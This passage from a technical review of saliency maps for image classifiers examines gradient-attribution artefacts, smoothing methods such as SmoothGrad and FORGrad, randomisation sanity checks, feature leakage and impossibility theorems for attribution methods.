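| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The networks were slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the full images, by 0.012 to 0.035 on average. Four people who saw the selected pixels of 100 images named the right class 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of an image to reach 90% confidence. Those pixels often lay near the border, and in photographs of traffic lights and street signs they lay in the sky.

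These results show that scattered pixels can be enough for a network to classify an image, but not that the network depends on the pixels a saliency map marks, because on CIFAR-10 the search never used the input gradient. The pixels are also sufficient only against a blank background, whereas the full photograph gives the network other evidence.

Carter and colleagues take the accuracy of the new networks as proof that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns, but the networks could instead have learned to identify the class from the positions of the kept pixels. The search kept the pixels that best supported the original network's prediction, in the test images too. That prediction was right more than nine times in ten, so the choice of pixels may encode the class.

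The selected sets also depended heavily on the network. One ResNet18 reached 94.8% accuracy using only selected pixels, but a second ResNet18 with different random starting weights reached only 25.8% on the same pixels. Saliency maps also differ between retrained networks, so each network may really be sensitive to its own set of scattered pixels.

Which pixels count as sufficient also depends on the search method. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) looked for sufficient sets of pixels for 15 ImageNet models by first masking large regions and then refining the ones that mattered. The sets covered between 5% and 25% of the image, depending on the model. Earlier studies of their search tool found that its sets almost always lie on the object or overlap it. For Inception V3 the average was 24%, more than twice what Carter and colleagues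 found, even though Kelly and colleagues used a weaker requirement, that the class stay in first place rather than reach 90% confidence. Misclassified images needed larger sets than correctly classified ones in all 15 models, whereas Carter and colleagues had found the opposite on CIFAR-10. So at least some of the strangeness of the sparse subsets probably comes from using a search that can pick pixels one at a time.

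## What do methods that remove the patterns change?

Blurring a finished saliency map changes only the map itself. Some methods compute the gradient differently, which does not change the network's predictions but may produce a map that no longer shows its true derivative. Others change the network, so the map can be a correct gradient, but of the modified network rather than the original.

### SmoothGrad blurs the function

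SmoothGrad's average over noisy copies is, as mentioned earlier, the gradient of a blurred version of the class score. To see why, define the blurred score as the average over all possible noisy copies,

$$\bar S_c(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[S_c(x+\epsilon)\big], \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

The noise does not depend on $x$, so the derivative can move inside the average:

$$\nabla \bar S_c(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla S_c(x+\epsilon)\big].$$

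The right-hand side is SmoothGrad with infinitely many copies. Averaging 50 copies leaves a random error about a seventh as large as the variation between single gradients.

The blur multiplies a wave of frequency $\omega$ by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$. The one-pixel score used earlier combines a slow wave with one 20 times as fast. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the slow wave keeps 82% of its height and the fast one practically disappears. The slope at $x=0$ falls from 1.32 to 0.05, and 0.05 is the correct slope for the blurred function but not for the original.

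This blur acts across brightness values rather than image positions, so it does not smooth out a grid. In the previous section's five-pixel example, the gradient is (1, 1, 2, 1, 1) while both ReLUs are active. If all the pixels are 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.1, both stay active in practically every noisy copy, and the middle pixel remains twice as bright as its neighbours. Patch borders remained in Bacha and George's transformer maps after SmoothGrad for the same reason. Averaging removes a grid only if the copies move relative to it, as they do in DAVE. Averaging over separately trained networks keeps any grid that the networks share.

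### FORGrad filters the gradient

FORGrad, by Muzellec and colleagues, smooths across positions instead. It applies a Fourier transform to the gradient, sets every wave above a cut-off frequency to zero, and transforms the result back. The attribution method then uses this filtered gradient in place of the raw one.

If $P$ stands for the filter and $\varepsilon$ for a small change to the image, then

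$$\varepsilon \cdot P\nabla S_c = (P\varepsilon)\cdot \nabla S_c.$$

The filtered gradient therefore gives the network's response to only the smooth part of a change to the image. Unlike SmoothGrad, which replaces the network's function, FORGrad keeps it and restricts which changes to the image the gradient measures.

Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the highest faithfulness score, which they define as the insertion score minus the deletion score. The insertion test adds pixels to a baseline image, starting with the highest-ranked, so a high score is better. The deletion test replaces pixels with a baseline value in the same order, and a low score is better. They tried cut-offs on 1,280 ImageNet images, separately for each network and attribution method, and measured the results on 1,280 others.

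| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.35 | −0.02 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | −0.09 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.15 |
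| SquareGrad | 0.36 → 0.36 | −0.02 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.17 |

On ResNet50, SmoothGrad gained the most. VarGrad and SquareGrad, which averages the squares of the noisy gradients, gained nothing. RISE, which masks random parts of the image and records the output, still had the best score, 0.41, but it took 626 seconds for 100 images, compared with 48 for filtered SmoothGrad.

The transformer benefited less, and three of the seven methods tested on it did not improve. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to smoother gradients and to the absence of pooling and striding in transformers. The second reason is not quite right, since the transformer's patch embedding is a convolution with a stride of 16.

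They also expect the filter to do nothing where it cannot help, because "no filtering" is one of the available cut-offs. The drop from 0.11 to 0.07 for Integrated Gradients on ConvNeXt contradicts this. A cut-off chosen on one set of images can do slightly worse on another, but this drop seems large for that, and they do not explain it.

Filtering before removing the signs can give a different result from filtering afterwards. If a region's derivatives are 1, −1, 1, −1, filtering first gives 0 everywhere and the region is black, whereas taking absolute values first gives 1 everywhere and the region stays bright however much it is blurred. In the ResNet50 tests, SmoothGrad reached 0.37 when the gradients were filtered but only 0.32 when the finished map was, while the plain gradient reached 0.28 either way. The FORGrad function in Xplique, an attribution library from DEEL, filters finished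 maps, with a default setting of 15, so it uses the order that improved SmoothGrad less.

### What a cut-off of 10 erases

In one of Muzellec and colleagues' examples, gradient times input worked best with a cut-off of 10. On a 224-pixel image, a pattern that repeats every $p$ pixels has $224/p$ cycles per image.

| Period in pixels | Cycles per image | Survives if 10 is a radius | Survives if 10 is a width |
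|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 112 | no | no |
| 8 | 28 | no | no |
| 16 | 14 | no | no |
| 32 | 7 | yes | no |

The last two columns differ because the paper's scale is ambiguous. Muzellec and colleagues label the cut-off in cycles per image but let it run up to 224, while a row of 224 pixels can hold at most 112 cycles. If the cut-off is a radius from the centre of the spectrum, a value of 10 keeps periods of about 22 pixels and longer. If it is the full width of the part kept, a value of 10 keeps only 5 cycles on each side of the centre, so the shortest period kept is about 45 pixels.

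On both readings, the filter removes the grids that strides and patches produce with periods of 2, 8 and 16 pixels, but it also removes any real dependence with the same period. If every photograph of one class came from a website that compressed its images heavily, leaving faint edges every 8 pixels, and the network learned to use those edges, its gradient would contain a real 8-pixel grid. The filter would delete that grid along with the one from the strides. This would barely affect the search for the best cut-off, because the search averages over images from a thousand classes.

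A compact shortcut remains more visible after filtering. If the gradient is a uniform 5-by-5-pixel square, as a white mark in the corner might produce, a circular cut-off at 10 cycles lowers its peak to about 15% and spreads it into a spot about 27 pixels wide. Once the software rescales the map to full brightness, a viewer may still see the spot, but not the mark's size or shape.

### Which maps do the scores favour?

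Muzellec and colleagues also scored random maps that did not depend on the network. Some contained a single smooth blob in a random place, and others contained the same values scattered over the image.

| Map | Deletion | Insertion | Faithfulness | μFidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.189 | 0.390 |
| Random blob | 0.205 | 0.187 | −0.018 | 0.140 |
| Random scatter | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.041 | 0.310 |

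μFidelity sets random groups of pixels to a baseline and correlates the drop in the output with the total attribution of each group. Random scatter gets about 80% of the real gradient's score on this measure and more than twice the score of a random blob. Muzellec and colleagues conclude that μFidelity favours high frequencies, which would explain why it barely moved when they filtered the gradients. A small drop in μFidelity is therefore weak evidence that filtering harmed a map.

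The deletion half of the faithfulness score has such a bias, although they see none in faithfulness. A random scattered map scores almost as well on deletion as the real gradient, perhaps because removing scattered pixels damages texture all over the image, while removing a blob leaves most of it intact. Insertion separates the real gradient from both random maps. The combined score slightly favours scattered maps. This makes FORGrad's gains more credible, because its filter makes maps less scattered.

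The gains from filtering depend on what replaces the missing pixels. When Muzellec and colleagues used random noise instead of zeros, the score of unfiltered Integrated Gradients on ResNet50 fell from 0.24 to 0.06, a larger change than any that filtering produced. SmoothGrad's gain from filtering shrank from 0.14 to 0.03. With noise, filtering left scores on the deletion test, which removes pixels to destroy a prediction, the same or worse for six of the seven methods. Nearly all of the remaining improvement came from the insertion test, which adds regions back to restore the prediction.

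Both tests also use only the ranking of pixels by brightness, so they ignore how much brighter one pixel is than another. Neither can show whether the filter removed an artefact or a shortcut, because both measure changes in the output, not their cause.

### Changing the backward pass

A strided layer's backward pass inserts zeros between neighbouring gradients. Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017), in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, fill these gaps with copies of the gradients instead. They stretch the gradient to the size that the layer's output would have had with a stride of 1, and then apply the kernel with a stride of 1. For an input of width $A$, a kernel of width $M$ and $O$ pixels of padding on each side, that size is

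$$A + 2O - M + 1.$$

With $A = 224$, $M = 3$ and $O = 1$, a row of 112 gradients becomes a row of 224. If the kernel is (1, 1, 1) and the incoming gradient is 1 everywhere, the ordinary backward pass gives 2, 1, 2, 1, while the altered one gives 3, 3, 3, 3. The altered pass removes the grid, but it also removes the correct information that the network is twice as sensitive to every other pixel.

Oramas and colleagues combined this step with guided backpropagation and started from selected filters inside the network rather than from a logit. The grid faded most visibly when they started from lower layers. Besides visual examples, their main test of the new backward pass was to cover the parts of the image that each map ranked highest, up to 30% of the image, and measure the effect on the network's confidence. On average, this effect differed by 2% between the new maps and those from ordinary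 guided backpropagation. The cleaner maps seem to mark regions of about the same importance, but the test does not show that they are more faithful.

In 2024, Herdt and colleagues proposed a simpler change, which they call a backward hook. It makes four copies of the gradient that a strided layer would normally pass on, shifted by zero or one pixel horizontally and vertically, and passes on their average instead. In one dimension, for example, 2, 1, 2, 1 and its shifted copy 1, 2, 1, 2 average to 1.5 everywhere. The hook doesn't change the forward pass, so the predictions stay the same.

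### Changing the network

Herdt and colleagues' second method, the forward hook, moves the shifting into the forward pass. Each strided layer runs four times on shifted inputs and outputs the average, so ordinary backpropagation produces the smoothed gradient. The resulting map is the true gradient of the modified network, but that network makes different predictions from the original.

Herdt and colleagues' third method replaces each strided layer with two 3-by-3 convolutions with a stride of 1 and, between them, a bilinear interpolation that shrinks the feature map. They train each replacement to reproduce the original layer's output while the rest of the network stays frozen, and they call the result a bilinear surrogate.

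They tested all three methods on maps for hidden layers and left each network's first strided layer unchanged, so the results do not show how much cleaner an input-gradient map would become. They measured roughness as total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring values, after putting all maps on the same scale.

| | Surrogate | Backward hook | Forward hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 accuracy (originally 73.29%) | 73.12% | unchanged | 53.25% |
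| ResNet50 accuracy (originally 76.15%) | 76.05% | unchanged | 73.00% |
| Total variation of gradient maps | −12.6% | −19.5% | −21.8% |
| Insertion score of DeepLift maps | +2.14% | +0.84% | −7.02% |
| Deletion score of DeepLift maps | +11.8% | +16.2% | +44.2% |

The forward hook gave the smoothest maps, but on ResNet34 they explain a network that is 20 percentage points less accurate than the original. The surrogate's predictions stayed much closer to the original's. For ResNet34, the changes in the probabilities of all 1,000 classes added up to 0.095 per image on average, compared with 0.958 for the forward hook.

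A surrogate can match the original model's predictions closely and still be sensitive to different pixels, because small, rapid variations in a model's output can dominate its gradient without changing its predictions.

In a network that marks tumours on tissue scans, the surrogate's maps for an early hidden layer picked out individual cell nuclei. Herdt and colleagues recommend trying the backward hook first, because it needs no training, and building a surrogate only if the resulting maps are useful.

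Adversarial training changes the network much more. Margeloiu and colleagues found that it produced cleaner maps of skin lesions, and in Shah and colleagues' experiments it stopped the gradient from highlighting an empty block. Herdt and colleagues tested one adversarially trained ResNet50, which reached only 57.89% accuracy on ImageNet. For this network, Integrated Gradients scored best on both insertion and deletion when computed at the input, while for the ordinary ResNet50 its best maps came from hidden layers. This is consistent with the idea that adversarial training cleans up the input gradient.

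Adversarial training does not seem to remove the grid. The backward hook reduced the total variation of the adversarially trained network's gradient maps by 18.7%, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary ResNet50. The reduction may be larger because its maps have less speckle, so the grid makes up more of the remaining roughness.

### Why did deletion get worse?

Herdt and colleagues found that all three of their methods worsened the deletion score. They suggest that strided layers make the original network rely on some pixels more than others, while the surrogate relies on pixels more evenly.

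A cell of four pixels shows how this could happen. If the pixels all have the value 1 and the weights are 4, 2, 2 and 1, the network's score is 9, and deleting the most important pixel removes 44% of it. If each weight is 2.25, the score is still 9, but deleting any one pixel removes only 25%. The evenly weighted network therefore gets a worse deletion score even if its map is correct.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the backward hook also worsened the deletion score by 16.2% without changing the network. With the hook, smoothing the map may obscure which positions matter most. If so, the grid contained correct information about the network, and removing it made the map less faithful.

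But scattered maps also get better deletion scores even when they are random, as Muzellec and colleagues' control showed, so a smoother map might score worse for that reason alone. The control is only loosely comparable, since it scattered single pixels and each value in a hidden-layer map covers several. Shifting the grid in the original map by one position, a test Herdt and colleagues do not report, would help to separate the two explanations. If the deletion score stayed just as good, scatter would be enough to explain it, whereas a worse score would mean that the network does depend more on the marked positions.

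### Coarse structure first

Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from a black image to the photograph, but other paths can give different attributions. For $F = x_1x_2$, with both pixels rising from 0 to 1, the straight path credits each pixel with 0.5. A path that raises $x_1$ to 1 before raising $x_2$ credits $x_1$ with 0, because changing $x_1$ has no effect while $x_2$ is 0, and credits $x_2$ with 1. Both sets of attributions sum to 1, so completeness gives no reason to prefer either path.

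Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, use this freedom to bring in coarse structure before fine detail. For each colour channel, they take the difference $\Delta$ between the photograph and the black image and apply a singular value decomposition,

$$\Delta = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each term is a simple pattern, formed by multiplying a column of numbers by a row of numbers, and $s_i$ is its strength. The strongest pattern enters during the first 40% of the path, a pattern half as strong enters between 30% and 70%, and the weakest enter during the last 40%. Gradients computed early in the path therefore come from images with little fine detail.

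On ImageNet, the new method raised insertion minus deletion from ordinary Integrated Gradients' 0.159 to 0.342 on ResNet18, and from 0.192 to 0.378 on InceptionV3, but took about 16% more computing time. The strongest competing method, which gradually sharpens a blurred photograph, reached 0.312 and 0.347 on the same networks, but it beat the new method on pet breeds and flowers with ResNet18.

The shape of the removed region can reveal the class to the network, which distorts insertion and deletion scores. Kim, Lee and colleagues therefore added a test designed to limit this effect and comparisons with object outlines, and their method did well on both. They caution that the mathematical argument for their path does not show that the attributions are faithful.

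The decomposition orders patterns by strength, not by frequency. A perfect checkerboard is one alternating column times one alternating row, so a strong checkerboard in the photograph counts as a single strong pattern and enters the path early. Unlike FORGrad, the method could therefore preserve a strong periodic shortcut. It has no mechanism for removing a grid caused by strides, because every gradient along the path passes backward through the same layers.

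### When high frequencies help

FORGrad and the coarse-to-fine path both treat fine detail as unreliable. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025) makes the balance between fine and coarse detail adjustable. The method splits the photograph's spectrum into a low and a high frequency band and adds separate random disturbances to each. A weight $\alpha$ sets the balance, from only high frequencies at 0 to only low frequencies at 1. The method then collects gradients from these altered images while moving the photograph step by step towards a different classification.

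In the revised results, the best single weight favoured low frequencies for ResNet-50 (0.7), VGG-16 and ViT-B/16 (both 0.8), and high frequencies for Inception-v3 (0.4) and MaxViT-T (0.1). With these weights, the method's insertion score beat that of AttEXplore, a similar method that disturbs all frequencies alike, by up to 15.4% on four of the five networks. The two methods tied on Inception-v3.

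These results are a reason not to assume that fine detail is always noise. They do not directly contradict FORGrad, however, because the weights apply to the frequencies of the input image, not those of the saliency map.

Yavari and colleagues also chose the weight separately for each image with a short version of the insertion test. This raised the full insertion score on all five networks. But the resulting maps matched the boxes around the objects better than the fixed-weight maps did in only three of ten comparisons, and worse in one. On Inception-v3, the brightest point fell inside the box in 87.1% of images, compared with 89.4% for AttEXplore.

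A map that agrees less with the boxes can still be correct, since the network may use the background. But a method tuned on insertion will tend to score well on insertion, whether or not its maps are better in other ways. FORGrad needs an independent check too, because its cut-off is chosen by insertion minus deletion and its largest reported gains are on that same score.

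## Do saliency maps reflect what the model has learned?

Input-gradient maps change a great deal when researchers replace a network's trained weights with random ones. Some attribution methods produce cleaner pictures but fail this check, because their maps change little. Passing the check shows that a map depends on the network, but it doesn't show that the network based its decision on the bright pixels.

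### Replacing the weights

Some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) concluded that looking at a map is a poor way to judge it and proposed two randomisation tests instead.

The weight test compares a map for the trained network with maps computed as the weights are replaced with random numbers, one layer after another, from the output layer down until no trained weights remain. For Inception v3 on ImageNet, this takes 17 steps. A variant randomises only one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others. If the map hardly changes, it can't help anyone find a fault in the network.

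They compared maps with four measures. Two are Spearman rank correlations, which compare how two maps rank the pixels, one using signed values and the other ignoring the signs. The third, the structural similarity index, compares small neighbourhoods of the two maps, and the fourth correlates the directions of their edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with pure noise, and all four measures averaged less than 0.002 in absolute value.

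The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation failed, as did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided-backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. In one example, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps of a child's bone X-ray for a network trained to estimate age and for the same network with random weights.

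Maps from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of Inception v3 had lost their trained weights. Their rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when signs were ignored, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Multiplying by the image explains much of the remaining similarity. It sets the map to 0 at black pixels, so a white digit on black keeps its shape even if the gradient is meaningless. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random numbers, and the structure of the input still dominated the result.

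### Replacing the labels

In their other test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised the shuffled labels of more than 95% of the training images. The network could only guess on new images. They compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The maps from the input gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, although the network had learned nothing general about digits. The maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake them for legitimate ones.

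### How an untrained filter draws edges

Adebayo and colleagues used a tiny network to show why a map can look meaningful without any training. It applies one 3-by-3 filter $w$ to a grey image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the ReLU at position $(i,j)$ is active and 0 elsewhere. Away from the border, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl},$$

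up to the order in which one numbers the filter's weights. The weights are the same everywhere, so the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. In a uniform region they are all active or all inactive, and the gradient is constant. Near an edge, some are active and others are not.

A single row of pixels is enough to see this. Take the arbitrary kernel (−2, 1, 2) with a stride of 1, and a long row that drops from 0.9 to 0.1:

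| Pixel value | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU centred here | active | active | inactive | inactive | active | active |
| Gradient | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

The gradient is 1 in both flat regions and differs from 1 only near the edge, and all of these values are correct derivatives. An outline in a saliency map can therefore be a true property of the network without being something it learned. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that the same principle may apply to deeper networks, but derived it only for one layer.

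This makes the weight test harder to interpret. Randomising only the top layers doesn't change the ReLU patterns in the lower layers, so even a perfectly correct map may keep some of its structure. A grid can also survive, because randomising weights doesn't change the strides. Suppose that two networks have independent, normally distributed gradients, but the stride makes the gradients at even pixels typically twice as large as those at odd pixels in both. The rank correlation between the two maps is then 0 for signed values and about 0.13 for absolute values, so the maps would easily pass the test even though they contain the same grid.

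A useless method can also pass the test easily. A method that ignored the network and drew new random noise each time would produce a completely different map at every step.

### Does the outcome depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method may fail the weight test mainly because of the test images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the right map for a trained network highlights the digit, and an untrained network may respond to it too. The two maps then look alike even if the method describes both networks well. ImageNet photographs often cause a similar problem because they show one centred object.

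They express this as a causal problem. The task determines which network gets trained and also which images the test uses, so it can distort the apparent effect of training on the map. Their remedy is to average over several tasks $t$ that could have produced the image $x$:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\Pr(t \mid x).$$

Here $S(x; M_t)$ is the map for a network trained on task $t$, and $S(x; M')$ is the map for an untrained one. A method is insensitive to the network only if the two maps are identical.

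For their new tasks, they chose ones in which a trained network should attend to something different from an untrained one:

- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. On intact digits, its guided-backpropagation map differed clearly from the untrained network's.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both reached 99% accuracy, and their maps highlighted different objects.
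- They placed two small photographs together in random order, for example an espresso and a baboon, where only one determined the label. After training to about 77% accuracy, a ResNet18's positive attributions fell on the relevant photograph.

Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed these tests. This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation's maps are independent of the network. However, the evidence is example pictures without similarity scores, and someone looking only at the map for the bone X-ray still could not tell whether the network had been trained. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should use a method that ignores the network, but conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between the methods that pass.

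### The same probabilities, a different map

A map can also change when the network's predictions do not. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. The softmax then gives

$$\frac{e^{S_c(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{S_c(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}} = P_c(x),$$

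so every probability stays the same for every image. But the gradient of each logit becomes $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$, and $g$ can be anything.

Take the two-pixel "cat" score from the beginning, $3x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 1$, add a "dog" score of $x_1 + 0.5x_2$, and let $g = 10x_2$. For the image (0.2, 0.8):

| | Original network | With $10x_2$ added to both logits |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of "cat" | (3, −0.5) | (3, 9.5) |
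| Gradient of "dog" | (1, 0.5) | (1, 10.5) |
| Difference of the gradients | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Probability of "cat" | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The first pixel is brighter than the second in the original "cat" map, but the altered map reverses this. If $g$ summed the pixels with alternating signs and multiplied the result by a large factor, it would add a perfect checkerboard to every class's map without changing any prediction.

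*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) tested such an alteration on a VGG19 trained on ImageNet. It reports that heatmaps computed from the altered network's logits highlighted the upper left corner regardless of the class, but that the alteration did not change heatmaps computed from the network's probabilities.

The argument undermines the belief that one logit's gradient must explain why the network prefers one class to another. The gradient is still correct, because the altered logit does depend on the second pixel as the map shows. The argument also doesn't affect the difference between two logits' gradients, which describes how a pixel shifts the balance between those classes. Taking this difference won't remove a grid caused by strides, though, because both gradients pass backward through the same layers.

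Ordinary training doesn't add a hostile $g$, which leaves open why the gradients of ordinary networks have any recognisable structure. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that a logit also acts as a rough measure of how typical an image is of its class. If we interpret $e^{S_c(x)}$ as an unnormalised probability density over images, the logit gradient is the direction that most quickly makes an image of class $c$ more typical. Networks whose implicit density fits real photographs better should then have clearer maps.

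They tested this by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with different penalties. Score-matching was meant to improve the fit, anti-score-matching to worsen it, and a third penalty to keep gradients small. To check the fit, they generated images by following each network's gradient from random inputs, then measured how often an independently trained classifier recognised the intended class.

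| Network | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score-matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Small gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

The two networks with the best generated images also had the cleanest gradient maps, and the anti-score-matching network had the noisiest. This supports the hypothesis, but the penalties also change how smooth the network is, and smoothness alone can reduce speckle.

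Srinivas and Fleuret deleted the pixels that each map ranked lowest and measured how well the ordinary network still classified the images. Maps taken from the score-matching and small-gradient networks did better on this test than the ordinary network's own gradient, presumably because they mark the object more cleanly. This is a problem for the usual tests of maps, since a map that describes a different network can score higher than the network's own.

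They advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients for interpretation where possible, but the alternatives also have problems. The shift does not affect the gradient of the loss, but a tiny, fast ripple added to the loss can dominate that gradient, as with any derivative. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), the results of gradient-based methods varied considerably depending on whether they explained logits or probabilities, and logits gave better localisation.

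### Sensitive to places where nothing is

The feature leakage that Shah and colleagues found in their images of a digit and a meaningless square shows both where the gradient reflects what a network has learned and where it does not. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy on this dataset, called BlockMNIST, which contains only the digits 0 and 1. Blanking the square left almost every prediction unchanged, even though the gradient was bright there. When Shah and colleagues trained networks on a version with the digit always at the top, the gradients highlighted the digit and suppressed the square, as the leakage hypothesis predicts. These networks classified digits at the top perfectly, but their accuracy was only about 55% when the digit was at the bottom, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

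So the gradient correctly showed where each network could respond to a digit. It was dark at the bottom when the network had learned nothing about digits there. But it did not show which half of a particular image held the evidence.

In a simplified dataset, each image has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which gives the class, and all the others are 0. The sum of the first five numbers classifies every image correctly, and its gradient is 1 at all five positions, including the four that are 0. A linear classifier's gradient is the same for every image, so it can't single out the position that holds the signal. Shah and colleagues prove that training an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can also produce a gradient that is equally large everywhere the signal could be and zero where it never is. Unlike the linear classifier, this network could have singled out the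 right position, and it did after adversarial training.

Leakage also occurs with methods other than the plain gradient. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation (which distributes the output backward through the layers) and occlusion (which covers patches of the image and measures the change in output) all marked the square. None of them marked it when the digit stayed at the top.

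This seems to conflict with Yona and Greenfeld's results on paired photographs, where the position of the relevant photograph was also random but the maps still highlighted it. The difference may arise because the square in BlockMNIST is always the same, so the network can respond to it without making mistakes, as with the fixed noise patch in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The irrelevant photographs varied, and a network that responded to them would have made mistakes. Another possible explanation is that Yona and Greenfeld looked at positive attributions, which can hide a negative response. Nobody has reported a test that distinguishes between these explanations.

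On ordinary datasets, Shah and colleagues' retraining test gave its worst results for ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet. When the new network was given less than about 40% of the pixels, it classified images better from those with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest. With 20% of the pixels, using the highest-ranked pixels instead of the lowest-ranked lowered accuracy by roughly 5 percentage points for DenseNet121 and raised it by roughly 2 for Inception V3 and 1 for VGG11, compared with a gain of about 15 for adversarially trained versions. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the test's main limitation is its assumption that the new network learns the same features as the original.

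They also checked whether the poor results came from leftover random weights. Gradient values before and after training were uncorrelated, and those after training were at least ten times as large. Training therefore determines most of the gradient's scale, but retraining from different starting weights can still rearrange a map.

### An impossibility theorem

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, which means that its attributions sum to the change in output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for some questions, this property is a reason to trust the method less than the plain gradient.

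For a network $f$ with a single input pixel, an image where that pixel is 1, and a black baseline of 0, completeness requires the attribution to equal $f(1) - f(0)$. If $f(x) = x$, the attribution is 1, and brightening the pixel raises the output. If $f$ instead climbs steeply from 0 to 2 at $x = 0.5$ and then falls to 1 at $x = 1$, the attribution is still 1, but brightening the pixel near $x = 1$ lowers the output, so the attribution alone can't distinguish the two functions.

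The theorem extends this to many pixels for every method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a function is a sum of one-pixel functions, each pixel gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. The theorem covers Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which satisfy both conditions, but not the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME.

The first assumption is that the pixel can vary continuously over a range around its current value, and that at least part of the baseline lies outside that range, as when a bright pixel is compared with black. The second is that the family of possible networks is rich enough to combine any local behaviour under test with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

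Suppose someone uses such an attribution to decide between two hypotheses, for example that the output ignores a watermark pixel or that it responds to it. Let specificity be the guaranteed rate of correct answers when the first is true, and sensitivity the guaranteed rate when the second is true. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, which is already the limit.

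The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every network in the family, including networks that no training run would produce. It does not prove that Integrated Gradients fails on a particular trained network. For the simple functions $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$, Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all experiments.

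*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a different impossibility result. Separate scores for each feature cannot represent even very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, but scores for whole groups can. For images, this suggests attributing importance to regions rather than single pixels, which would also make a fine grid less prominent.

### The question the gradient does answer

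The best defence of the input gradient is that it correctly shows whether an output responds to a sufficiently small change in one pixel, though it shows only that. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a threshold on the gradient can separate a clear response from a weak one without error, while complete and linear methods are still not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

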